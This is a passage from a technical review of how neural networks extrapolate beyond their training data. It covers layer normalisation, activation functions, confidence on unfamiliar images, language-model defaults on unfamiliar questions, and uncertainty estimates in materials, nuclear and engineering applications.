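With ε = 0.001, a z of 10 becomes 9.9995 and a z of 1,000 becomes 707. The output can't exceed 1,000, but a smaller ε can raise that limit arbitrarily high. The network then behaves like one without normalisation over any range of inputs that matters. Such weights require enormous biases, which gradient descent is unlikely to produce from ordinary starting values. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about training.

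*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) analyses several other kinds of normalisation, including batch normalisation, and finds that each layer lowers the network's Lipschitz constant (its greatest possible steepness) when the variance of its inputs is large. But batch normalisation computes its mean and variance from a batch of examples only during training, and normally uses stored values afterwards. It is then an affine layer, so the output of a ReLU network that contains it still eventually follows a straight line along every ray. A skip connection around a layer normalisation can also let the output keep growing, unless another normalisation follows.

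### Tests on curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues first trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic, each with one input. On average over five starting points, the plain networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Placing the normalisation before the first hidden layer, the last or both made little difference. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, where the trend does continue. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that layer normalisation solves extrapolation.

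The networks then predicted a measure of structural difference between proteins from nine physical and chemical features. They were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, R² was 0.50 wherever the normalisation was placed and 0.31 for the plain network. On held-out smaller proteins, all the networks scored between 0.58 and 0.60. The plain network made more extreme predictions, and its errors rose fastest with surface area.

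Bounded predictions can't be the whole explanation. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, also makes bounded predictions, because each tree has a finite set of output values. It had the best score on the smaller proteins, 0.61, and the worst on the larger ones, 0.27. The level at which a method's predictions flatten out evidently matters too, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that level to be a good one.

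The last experiment estimated age from photographs. A fixed, pretrained image network supplied the features, and two hidden layers made the prediction. The training images came from four of the dataset's five ethnic categories, and the unfamiliar images from the fifth, labelled "Others". Across 250 runs, normalisation before the first hidden layer gave an R² of 0.47 on the unfamiliar images, and normalisation before both gave 0.42. On familiar images, the scores were 0.68 and 0.66. Normalisation before the second layer alone did less well, but still clearly better than no normalisation.

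The photographs in the fifth category are unfamiliar but don't have larger pixel values, so the theorem about distant inputs doesn't directly explain this gain. Normalisation also changes how a network learns. Ziomek and colleagues used different learning rates for some of the networks, although the best one had the same rate as the plain network.

### Activation functions that flatten, straighten or multiply

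An activation function that levels off can also bound the output. Tanh stays between −1 and 1, so the output of a network with one hidden layer of tanh units can never differ from its output bias by more than the sum of the absolute output weights. Zhu and colleagues found that a scaled tanh can replace normalisation in large transformers, and Ziomek and colleagues suspect that this works because wide normalised layers already have a similar S-shape. In the one-input example, layer normalisation turns a unit's value wx + b into (wx + b)/√(x² + 1), which levels off at w for large positive x and at −w for large negative x.

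The plateau can be far from the data or at an implausible height. The function 20 tanh(0.05x) nearly matches the line y = x between −2 and 2, but it reaches 9.2 at x = 10 and only levels off near a height of 20. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with 64 sigmoid units, which flatten out at 0 and 1, to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target is only 9 at the edge of the data. The two plateaus can differ because each depends on which units are on at that end. As with normalisation, the spread of an ensemble of such networks levels off along with the predictions.

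The slopes that Rocha and colleagues measured showed that GELU networks keep growing on both sides. A network needs only two units to do this. GELU(x) is nearly zero far to the left and GELU(−x) is nearly zero far to the right, but their sum is x erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function. This sum approaches |x| away from zero, and is 1.91 at x = 2 and almost exactly 10 at x = 10.

GELU and ReLU differ by at most 0.17 for any input. In a network with one hidden layer, swapping one for the other with the same weights therefore changes the output by at most 0.17 times the sum of the absolute output weights, however far the input is from the data. GELU's smooth bend can still help near the data. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network of Rocha and colleagues followed x² more closely than their ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

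Gated units, common in recent language models, can make the growth faster instead. A gated unit multiplies an activation by a second affine function of the same input:

g(x) = A(w·x + b) (v·x + c),

where A is often GELU or Swish, which multiplies its input t by 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Along a ray on which w·x is positive, both factors grow in proportion to α, so the unit grows like α². Two such units can represent a parabola exactly. With one input and no biases,

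x Swish(x) + (−x) Swish(−x) = x²,

because the two logistic factors add up to 1. Stacking gated layers without normalisation squares the growth each time, to α⁴ after two layers and α⁸ after three.

Quadratic growth lets a network continue a quadratic trend correctly if training finds the right weights, but it also makes errors grow faster. A spurious term of 0.01x² changes a prediction by 0.01 at x = 1 and by 100 at x = 100. In a classifier, confidence approaches 1 sooner when the gap grows quadratically than when it grows linearly. If the weights are uncertain, the mean gap and its standard deviation both grow like α², so their ratio settles at a constant, as it does in a Bayesian ReLU network.

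Transformers usually normalise the values before they enter a gated block. Scaling up the values before normalisation then has almost no effect on the block's output, so the quadratic growth does not occur.

### Activation functions from nuclear physics

A more ambitious alternative is to choose functions that might describe the process behind the data. *Robust extrapolation in nuclear mass predictions using physics-related activation functions* (Kim, Chae and Smith, 2025) predicted the masses of atomic nuclei from their numbers of neutrons N and protons Z. Besides ReLU, the network used multiplication, division, logarithms, sines and powers such as N^x and Z^x, where x is the unit's input. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights removed some connections.

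They trained on 1,736 nuclei, then tested interpolation on 435 others from the same region and extrapolation on 377 at the outer edge of the measured range. The table gives root mean square errors in kiloelectronvolts for nuclei with at least eight neutrons and eight protons.

| Network | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based functions | 207 | 308 | 1.5 |
| ReLU, fully connected | 494 | 1,048 | 2.1 |
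| ReLU, convolutional | 318 | 531 | 1.7 |

The physics-based network was also better inside the range, so only part of its advantage is in extrapolation. Its predictions also stayed sensible much further outside the range. Nuclei have drip lines, beyond which they can't hold another neutron or proton. The physics-based network predicted both lines in good agreement with measurements, whereas the ReLU networks predicted no drip lines.

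The activation functions may not explain all of the improvement. Every 20 passes through the data, Kim and colleagues also penalised implausible masses outside the training region and large violations of a known relation between the masses of neighbouring nuclei. Functions like N^x can grow exponentially, so such penalties matter more for them than for ReLU. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they applied the same penalties to the ReLU networks. They also decided when to stop training each network by its error on some of the outer nuclei, and the reported errors include those nuclei.

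Choosing the functions was also a form of fitting. Adding another power function, or removing N^x and Z^x, raised the extrapolation error by roughly 10 to 20%. Including every candidate function and relying on the penalty to remove the useless ones usually made extrapolation worse. It would have been hard to tell which set of functions to use without some measurements beyond the training region.

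### Turning the straight line into a warning

A method can use the feature growth that makes a ReLU classifier overconfident to detect distant inputs, instead of preventing that growth. Along a ray, the values of the network's last hidden layer eventually have the form αu + c, where α increases with distance along the ray. If the vector u isn't zero, these values grow without bound, and a Gaussian density fitted to the features of the training examples falls towards zero like exp(−kα²) for some positive k.

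Natural posterior networks use such a density to decide how far to trust a prediction. They multiply it by a fixed budget to get a number n, called the evidence, which acts like a count of relevant training examples. If the prior is worth n₀ examples and has mean m₀, and the network predicts m, the combined prediction is

(n₀m₀ + nm) / (n₀ + n).

With m₀ = 0, n₀ = 1 and m = 5, the result is 4.5 when the evidence n is 9, and 0.45 when n is 0.1. Far from the data, m may grow linearly, but a Gaussian density shrinks much faster, so the product nm tends to zero and the result tends to the prior value m₀. *PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the evidence of these networks tends to zero far from the training set.

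However, a feature density can detect a distant input only if its features differ from those of the training data. In the three-unit network from the beginning, we can use the first unit's value as the only feature and fit a Gaussian to it over training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. At x = 10, the density is about 10⁻⁵³ of its peak. At x = −1,000, it is 22% of its peak, because the unit is off and has the same value as at the training input x = 0. Any density of this feature would be the same at both of those inputs.

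Layer normalisation before the features creates the same problem in every direction. The features then approach a fixed point along each ray instead of growing without bound, and the density at that point may be high. A network that relies on normalisation for stable predictions would need a density computed before the normalisation, for example on the input itself. Meinke and Hein's guarantee, described earlier, uses a density on the input, so neither inactive units nor normalisation can undermine it.

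Cheng and colleagues adapted natural posterior networks to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter a gene that was not altered in the training experiments. Their method, PRESCRIBE, represents each altered gene by a list of features, estimates the density of these features with a normalising flow (a flexible invertible network) and converts the density into evidence. When there is little evidence, the prediction falls back to the state of untreated control cells.

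A prediction of "no change" can therefore mean either that similar experiments showed no effect or that the network has no similar experiments to draw on, and the evidence distinguishes the two cases. PRESCRIBE's final score is the evidence minus the entropy of the predicted outcome, so naturally variable outcomes also count as uncertain. Using this score to discard doubtful predictions improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods. But training also rewarded the network for ranking its predictions in the same order as a measured distance between cell populations, so the result tests the whole method. The guarantee contributed at most a little to the improvement, because an unseen gene is not an input at infinity.

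Closer to the data, how well the method works depends on how well the density describes them. In the earlier example of Meinke and Hein's method, the estimated probability q that an input is familiar is still 0.58 at x = 1, and the classifier gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs there the same confidence. Even at the centre of the training data, q is only 0.67, which limits the confidence to 0.83 with two classes. Lowering the confidence further near the data would therefore also affect ordinary inputs.

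An input can have high density and still not resemble the training examples. With 100 independent standard normal features, nearly all examples lie about 10 units from the centre, yet the density at the centre is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times higher than at a typical example. A method that assigns more confidence to inputs with higher density would therefore be most confident at the centre, where practically no examples occur.

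## Experiments on images and text: confidence on unfamiliar inputs

The limit theorems apply to inputs scaled up without bound. They don't cover most unfamiliar images, such as sketches or photographs of new objects, because these have ordinary pixel values. In experiments, standard networks are usually less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but often still far too confident.

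### Confidence on other datasets and on noise

Hein and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured their mean confidence on images from outside the training dataset. They compared ordinary training with two methods that add noise images to the training data. To make the noise images, they shuffled the pixels of training images or chose pixel values at random, then blurred the result and restored its contrast.

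The first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), minimises

average of −ln p_y(x) + λ · average of ln max_k p_k(z).

The first average is the usual cross-entropy loss over training images x with correct class y. The second is the average logarithm of the network's confidence over noise images z, which is smallest when all K classes are equally probable. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1 and filled half of each batch with noise.

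The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), replaces the confidence at z with the highest confidence reachable by changing each pixel of z by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forty steps of gradient ascent approximate this maximum. A 200-step search of the same kind produced the "adversarial noise" for the tests.

The table gives mean confidence as a percentage. The other images are Fashion-MNIST (clothing) for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 for those trained on SVHN or CIFAR-100, and CIFAR-100 for those trained on CIFAR-10.

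| Trained on | Method | Test images | Other images | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 65.4 | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | CEDA | 98.7 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| MNIST | ACET | 98.6 | 23.9 | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 98.0 | 73.2 | 72.0 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | CEDA | 97.7 | 55.1 | 10.0 | 94.6 |
| SVHN | ACET | 97.8 | 43.5 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.9 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 100.0 |
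| CIFAR-10 | CEDA | 94.6 | 76.1 | 10.0 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 94.8 | 76.4 | 10.0 | 11.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.1 | 56.0 | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CEDA | 73.4 | 54.7 | 1.0 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ACET | 72.8 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

Even the ordinary networks were less confident on other images and on plain noise than on their own test images, but their confidence was still far above the minimum of 10% for ten classes and 1% for a hundred. Small adversarial changes to noise images raised it to 100% on all four datasets. Mean confidence doesn't show how high confidence can get on individual images. The ordinary MNIST network had a mean confidence of 49% on grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, but it reached 99.6% on one of them.

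CEDA removed the high confidence on noise, but it did so on adversarial noise only for MNIST. ACET removed both with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither method helped much with images that resemble the training data. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, ACET lowered confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3% but left confidence on CIFAR-100 unchanged. A digit classifier's high confidence on handwritten letters can even be correct, since an "o" may look exactly like a zero.

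ACET lowered confidence on noise images with valid pixel values, but it did not delay the rise in confidence under the unbounded scaling that the theorem describes. In the scaling test described earlier, noise images reached 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-100 at a median factor of 9.9 with both ordinary training and ACET. After the scaled images were clipped to the valid pixel range, the share with more than 95% confidence was 99.8% for the ordinary network and 0.0% for ACET.

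### A drift towards the best constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that, as high-dimensional inputs become less familiar, a network's predictions tend to move towards the best constant prediction it could make without using its input. They call this the optimal constant solution, the value c that minimises the average training loss L(c, y_i) over the labels y_i.

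This constant depends on the loss, and they tested three:

- With cross-entropy, it is the set of class frequencies in the training data. If the classes are equally common, moving towards it means losing confidence.
- With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the network predicts a mean and a standard deviation. The best constants are the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels.
- With squared error, it is the average label. Here the network predicted the reward for choosing each class or for abstaining.

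The experiments used eight datasets. Some of the unfamiliar inputs were damaged versions of familiar ones, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 images and blurred faces. Others had a new style, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, or clip art and paintings of furniture for a network trained on product pictures. Two datasets kept the classes but changed the subtypes within them. The rest were skin-lesion images from new countries and Amazon reviews by new customers. The image models were convolutional networks, including several ResNets, and the text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

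To measure unfamiliarity, Kang and colleagues trained a simple second classifier to tell the training data from the test data. For images, it was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network. The unfamiliarity score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test data. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if they separate perfectly. They plotted this score against the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant, using Kullback–Leibler divergence for the first two losses and squared error for the third. The distance fell as the score rose, fairly consistently across losses, architectures and kinds of shift.

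The Gaussian networks are the most informative case because they predicted a larger standard deviation on unfamiliar images. Outputs that all shrank towards zero would also make a classifier less confident, but shrinking alone can't explain this increase.

Kang and colleagues point out that a test set containing only one familiar type of image gets a high unfamiliarity score, because it is easy to distinguish from the full training set. The text result is weaker than the others. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified, and misclassified examples tend to have lower confidence even when they are familiar. The distance to the constant doesn't include accuracy, so a network that loses confidence on unfamiliar images can still be overconfident if its accuracy falls faster.

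They also found two exceptions. Adversarial changes to MNIST digits moved the predictions away from the constant, as in the tests of Hein and colleagues. Impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over an image, did the same when they added it to faces in an age-prediction task. The predicted ages rose, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

The drift can make a system cautious if the best constant is a cautious action. Kang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant prediction favours abstaining. Networks that predicted these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, and they received much higher rewards than a standard classifier,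 which had no option to abstain. A standard classifier could easily be made to abstain whenever its confidence is below 80%, the level at which choosing a class has an expected reward of zero. Kang and colleagues tested this rule only in a version calibrated on the unfamiliar images themselves, and that version did better than the reward-predicting networks.

### Why the biases take over

Kang and colleagues explain the drift by how an input's features change as they pass through the network. Layer i receives the values φ_i and computes ReLU(W_iφ_i + b_i), where only the product W_iφ_i depends on the input. They compared the average squared length of this product for familiar and unfamiliar images, using rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, this average shrank as the images became less familiar.

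Training seems to cause this by concentrating each weight matrix on the few directions in which familiar features vary. A smaller share of an unfamiliar image's features lay in the directions the matrix responds to most strongly. The rest contributed little, and this reduction accumulated from layer to layer.

When W_iφ_i is close to zero, the output depends mainly on the biases. Kang and colleagues set this product to zero in one of the last layers, and the resulting output closely matched the best constant. The two exceptions, adversarial digits and faces with impulse noise, also fit this account, since both produced larger features than the originals and moved the predictions away from the constant.

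The theory covers binary ReLU classifiers without biases, for inputs of length at most 1. Earlier work shows that gradient descent with very small steps tends towards the smallest weights that achieve a given margin on the training examples. In deep, wide networks, this pushes every weight matrix towards rank one. A rank-one matrix has the form uvᵀ and turns a feature vector φ into u(v·φ), so its output depends only on the component of φ along v. If an unfamiliar input's features are nearly perpendicular to v in even one layer, little signal reaches the network's output.

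The theorem bounds the average size of the output on such inputs by roughly C₀(ε + r), where ε is the average size of the features along the favoured direction. The remainder r doesn't depend on the inputs, so the bound stays above zero even when ε is zero. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that the features of unfamiliar inputs are small along the favoured direction, because training never optimises the network for such inputs, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

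A separate result covers a network with one bias b added to the output. After training, b is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples closest to the decision boundary. If these examples have the same class proportions as the whole training set, b favours the more common class, as the best constant does. But proportionality doesn't determine the size of b, so the close match with the best constant is mainly an experimental finding.

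### Larger inputs and inputs of a new kind

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence rises towards 1 along almost every ray, while Kang and colleagues found that it falls on unfamiliar images. Moving along a ray changes an input's length but not its direction, whereas noise, rotation or a new style mostly changes its direction, which can make the features smaller. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by α > 0 multiplies every feature and the output by α, so f(αx) = αf(x). The networks in the theory of Kang and colleagues therefore also become ever more confident as an input grows, and Kang and colleagues exclude this case by limiting the input's length to 1.

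A network with two inputs shows both effects. Suppose that the training inputs have length 1 and vary only in the first feature, and that three quarters of the labels belong to class 1. Let the gap between the logits be

g(x) = 4 ReLU(x₁) − 4 ReLU(−x₁) + ln 3.

The bias ln 3 alone gives class 1 a probability of 0.75, the best constant prediction. The table shows the confidence for inputs at various angles to the first axis.

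| Angle | Length 1 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.957 | 1.000 |
| 80° | 0.857 | 0.9997 |
| 90° | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Rotating the input away from the training data lowers the confidence to 0.75. Scaling the input up raises the confidence again at every angle except 90°, where the input moves parallel to the decision boundary, which is the exception in the theorem.

The number of input dimensions affects which effect is more likely. With one input dimension there are only two directions, so an input outside the training range must lie farther out in one of them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.018 (1/√3,072) with any given direction. An input in a random direction would have to be about 55 times longer to make up for that. The actual loss of signal is smaller because real photographs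 do not lie in random directions and a trained network responds to more than one direction.

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the results by noting that softmax and normalisation keep a network's values bounded. This explains why image classifiers don't produce ever larger outputs, but not why they approach the best constant, because a softmax output can also settle at complete certainty. The drift doesn't require normalisation, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation. Rocha and colleagues also warn that a drift to the constant may be the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to question a plausible average than an absurdly large number.

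### Larger image models

Later tests on larger models support the drop in confidence more clearly than the explanation for it. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, including many transformers. At a confidence threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, 53% of unfamiliar images also passed, averaged over all networks and five datasets. The averages for individual networks ranged from 27% for the best to 72% for a ResNet-50. If confidence were unrelated to familiarity, the share would be 95%, so confidence does tend to be lower on unfamiliar images.

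Müller and Hein also measured the length of the features just before the last layer. Noise images tended to have short features, as Kang and colleagues' explanation predicts, but natural photographs of unfamiliar objects often had longer features than photographs of familiar ones. Long features can still give small logits if they point in directions that the last weight matrix maps close to zero, and Kang and colleagues measured lengths after multiplication by the weights. Even so, these longer features are hard to reconcile with a signal that fades steadily through all the later layers. The ImageNet analysis by Kang and colleagues also tested a different kind of shift, using sketches and renditions of known classes rather than new objects.

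Detectors that fit a Gaussian density to a network's features can mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones when their feature vectors are short. When Müller and Hein halved the features of unfamiliar images in one transformer, the detector accepted all of them as familiar. Rescaling all feature vectors to length 1 before fitting the density reduced the average share of unfamiliar images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%. This normalisation can make such a detector miss inputs at infinity, but it helps here because the features of these images differ from those of familiar ones mainly in direction.

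Many transformers normalise their features before the last layer. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) describes a small vision transformer whose final layer normalisation largely fixes the length of its feature vector, which measured about 907 before normalisation and 12.7 after. Features can't shrink at that point, so an unfamiliar image can lower the confidence only by changing their direction.

Architecture alone doesn't determine how far confidence falls on unfamiliar images; the training recipe matters too. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, using 21 detection scores and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Up to 76% accuracy, the level of the standard recipe, more accurate networks were better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, the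 relationship was slightly negative (−0.08). Techniques that raise accuracy by blending training images narrowed the range of the largest logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more.

### Language models

Language models are pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples, and this changes the default they return to on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argued in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a fine-tuned model falls back on the answers it saw for unfamiliar fine-tuning questions, rather than on the average of all its training answers. When a fine-tuning question is about something the model doesn't know, the model can't work out the right answer, but it can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like.

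Tests of this on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it. In one experiment, the model was finetuned on four-option questions. The correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the finetuned model's probabilities approached 50% each for B and C. When the finetuning answers were spread evenly for both groups, the probabilities approached 25% for each letter.

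A second experiment used short trivia questions. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave this answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but assigned to random questions, and how often it gave them didn't depend on familiarity. Only the labels differed between the two models, so the comparison shows that the labels caused the difference in behavior, whereas the image study mostly found correlations.

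Rewards had the same kind of effect. When a correct answer scored 2 points and either a wrong answer or abstaining scored −3, a random guess among four options averaged −1.75 points. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions under this scoring, but abstained on them when abstaining carried no penalty.

The best constant prediction for the next token (a word or part of a word) is the frequency of each token in the training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that a model's less certain predictions were closer to these frequencies. But predictions can also be uncertain on familiar text, since many ordinary sentences have several likely continuations.

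They also found units that lower confidence through the final layer normalisation. These units add length to the feature vector in directions that hardly affect the logits. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3, and the other part, at right angles to it, has length 4. The total length is 5, so the first part's share is 0.6. If the other part grows to 40, this share falls to 0.07, and the logits after normalisation are about eight times smaller. The model can therefore lose confidence while its features before normalisation grow longer.

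A language model's default answer to an unfamiliar question may not look uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an idealised model that, on a question it has never seen, abstains with the correct probability and otherwise picks at random from the plausible answers. If such a model doesn't abstain when asked for a stranger's birthday, it names a random date. Each date has a low probability, but the reader sees only one specific date. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests language models on concepts that don't exist and finds that the models behave much as they do on rare concepts, where invented answers are more common.

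Language models' numerical predictions do not always drift towards a constant for extreme inputs. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) asked several language models, including GPT-4o, to predict the values of unknown functions, mostly for inputs between −5 and 5. Even without any example values, the predictions could follow a trend, such as a straight line, and some of these trends continued for inputs as large as 10,000. The model receives such a number as a few familiar digits, so the input is neither a scaled-up vector nor clearly of a new kind. Neither the limit theorems nor the drift towards a constant predicts what the model will do with it.

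## Studies of networks in use: materials, engineering, medicine and reinforcement learning

Tests on networks in real applications can show whether an uncertainty estimate would have warned its user in time, but they can rarely show that a network's linear pieces caused a failure, because the activation function, inputs and training method all differ between applications. Some of the networks below are not ReLU networks, so the theory predicts different behaviour for them.

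| Application | Activation function | What theory predicts far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Energies of carbon crystals | Tanh | Output levels off |
| Binding energies of nuclei | SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Output approaches a straight line |
| Engineering simulations | Not stated (transformer) | No exact prediction |
| Deaths in intensive care | ReLU | Logits follow straight lines, and confidence usually approaches 1 |
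| Values of a robot's actions | ReLU | Output follows a straight line, or stays bounded with layer normalisation |

### Carbon crystals: spread that falls as errors grow

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations do this accurately but slowly, so materials scientists train neural networks to reproduce their results. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the spread of an ensemble's predictions indicates how wrong such a network is.

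Their main network has three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. It receives a list of numbers describing an atom's surroundings and returns that atom's share of the total energy. The data consisted of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and one or two layers of graphene. They built ensembles of 100 members in four ways:

- For the bootstrap ensemble, they trained each network on a different random resample of the data.
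- For the random-initialisation ensemble, they changed only the starting weights, as in an ordinary deep ensemble.
- For the dropout ensemble, they switched off random units in one trained network.
- For the snapshot ensemble, they saved one network every 100 passes through the data, late in its training.

Typical energy errors were 6 to 9 millielectronvolts per atom on test arrangements similar to the training data, and the average spread was mostly about as large. Kurniawan and colleagues then tested arrangements outside the training data by stretching and compressing perfect crystals by up to 10%, or 20% for graphene and graphite. The spread rose at first, but more slowly than the error. Further out, it levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. They saw this with all four methods and all three crystals.

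The predictions were worst for diamond. As the crystal stretched, the predicted energy stayed flat while the true energy rose, and most of the true values lay outside the ensemble's band of one standard deviation. A spread that rises and then falls is also a poor warning signal, because a threshold on it could flag a moderately compressed crystal but miss a severely compressed one.

Tanh might explain the pattern, because when its units saturate at −1 or 1, the predictions and their spread level off. To check this, Kurniawan and colleagues looked at the last hidden layer of the bootstrap ensemble for graphene. At a lattice constant of 2.0 ångströms, far outside the data, the units' outputs clustered at the two extremes and the spread was low. At 2.3 ångströms, the outputs varied more and the spread was high. But near the crystal's normal size, well inside the data, the outputs also clustered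 at the extremes, so the team considered the check inconclusive.

That last observation doesn't rule out saturation as a cause, because training makes the members agree within the range of the training data whether or not their units are saturated. A stronger objection is that saturation explains why the spread stops growing but not why it becomes small, since the members' predictions can level off at different values. Training the same ensembles with ReLU units would be a more direct test.

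Kurniawan and colleagues also trained SchNet, a graph neural network, on the same data. It was also overconfident outside the data, and in some cases its spread levelled off. They don't state its activation function, but the original SchNet uses a shifted softplus, which keeps growing for positive inputs as ReLU does. If their version also used it, saturating units can't be the only cause.

Even an ensemble of ReLU networks might not have shown a linearly growing spread in this test. The numbers that describe an atom's surroundings don't change in proportion to the distances between atoms, so compressing a crystal doesn't move the network's input along a straight ray.

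Raising the ensemble's dropout rate helped for stretched diamond, where it widened the uncertainty band, but it hardly changed the error or the spread for compressed diamond. With 80% of the units switched off, the network predicted an almost flat energy curve.

### Atomic nuclei: spread that looks too large

Huang, Wendt and colleagues (2025) had the opposite problem in *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy*. Their networks predict a nucleus's binding energy per particle from its numbers of neutrons and protons. Each network has three hidden layers of 32 SiLU units, each followed by batch normalisation. SiLU, also called Swish, should make the output approach a straight line along every ray, as GELU does. Batch normalisation with stored values doesn't change this.

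The training set contained 2,789 nuclei from the region where measurements exist, but their energies came from a theoretical model that covers 10,393 nuclei. The model therefore also provided true values to compare with predictions far outside the training region.

One study compared an ensemble of 2,789 networks with Δ-UQ, which needs only one network. Δ-UQ replaces each input x with the pair (x − c, c), where the anchor c is one of the training inputs. During training, the network learns to make the same prediction for x with every anchor. The uncertainty at a new input is the standard deviation of the predictions across anchors. Far from the data, x − c takes values unlike those in training, so the predictions start to depend on the anchor.

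The ensemble and Δ-UQ gave similar uncertainties for a nucleus five steps outside the training region. At eight steps, the ensemble's uncertainty was about three times as large as Δ-UQ's, and much further out it was 10 to 100 times as large. The true energies stayed within three standard deviations of the Δ-UQ predictions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the ensemble greatly overestimates epistemic uncertainty because some of its networks make extreme predictions.

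The ensemble's spread was too large as an estimate of the error. But the extreme networks reproduced the training data well, so those data gave no clear reason to reject them. Their disagreement with the other networks is a fair sign that the data don't determine how the function continues beyond them. Δ-UQ, by contrast, explores variations around a single solution, but its uncertainty also grew very large far from the data when Huang and colleagues trained on measured energies instead.

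A few networks with extreme predictions can account for most of the standard deviation across networks. Suppose 99% of the predictions have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 1% have a standard deviation of 100, around the same mean. The standard deviation of the whole set is then about 10. An ensemble of five networks would include none from the extreme group 95% of the time, so its standard deviation would usually be about 1. The size of an ensemble can therefore affect whether its spread is judged too large or too small.

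The contrast with carbon fits the theory, since the outputs of tanh networks level off while those of SiLU networks keep growing. But this is weak evidence that the activation function caused the difference, because the two studies also used different inputs, network sizes and training procedures.

### Engineering simulations: alarms and error bars

Engineers use neural networks as surrogates for slow simulations of airflow and car crashes. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of estimating the uncertainty of such a network's predictions. They used GeoTransolver, a transformer for irregular shapes, but don't name its activation function.

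The first method puts a Gaussian process on top of the network's learned features and adds a small network that predicts the size of the remaining errors. The second is Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates. The third, tested only on car aerodynamics, is a deep ensemble of five networks.

For that test, they trained on 3,252 fastback cars, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and predicted the pressure and friction on the car's surface. The unfamiliar inputs were 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estate cars. The table shows how much the average pressure error and uncertainty rose from fastbacks to estate cars. The last two columns give AUROC scores for how well the uncertainty separated each unfamiliar type from fastbacks, where 0.5 is chance.

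| Method | Rise in error, estates | Rise in uncertainty, estates | Detection of estates | Detection of notchbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 24% | 4% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Dropout | 18% | 3% | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Ensemble | 35% | 11% | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The ensemble detected estate cars best, although its error also rose the most. No method reliably recognised notchbacks, but missing them did little harm because the pressure error rose by only 4 to 5%.

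Tangsali and colleagues summarise how the uncertainty responds to a new shape by dividing its growth factor by that of the error, so the ideal ratio is 1. For estate cars, the ratio is between 0.82 and 0.87, but a ratio this high is possible with little response. The Gaussian process's error grew by a factor of 1.235, so its ratio would have been 0.81 even if its uncertainty had not responded at all, compared with the actual 0.84.

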